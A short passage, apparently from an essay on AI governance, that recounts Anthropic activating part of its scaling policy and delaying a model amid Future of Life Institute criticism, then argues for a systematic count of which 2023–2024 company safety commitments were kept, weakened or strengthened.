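In mid-November Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. Public pressure continued, and the Future of Life Institute criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build its own successors. Anthropic had already decided by then to delay its next model, but neither its critics nor any regulator had the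 authority to require the delay.

These judgements rest on a handful of cases, and the three loosened rules are on the list because people had already noticed the change. A fairer test would take every commitment AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, including the routine ones, and count how many they kept, weakened or strengthened once compliance became burdensome.
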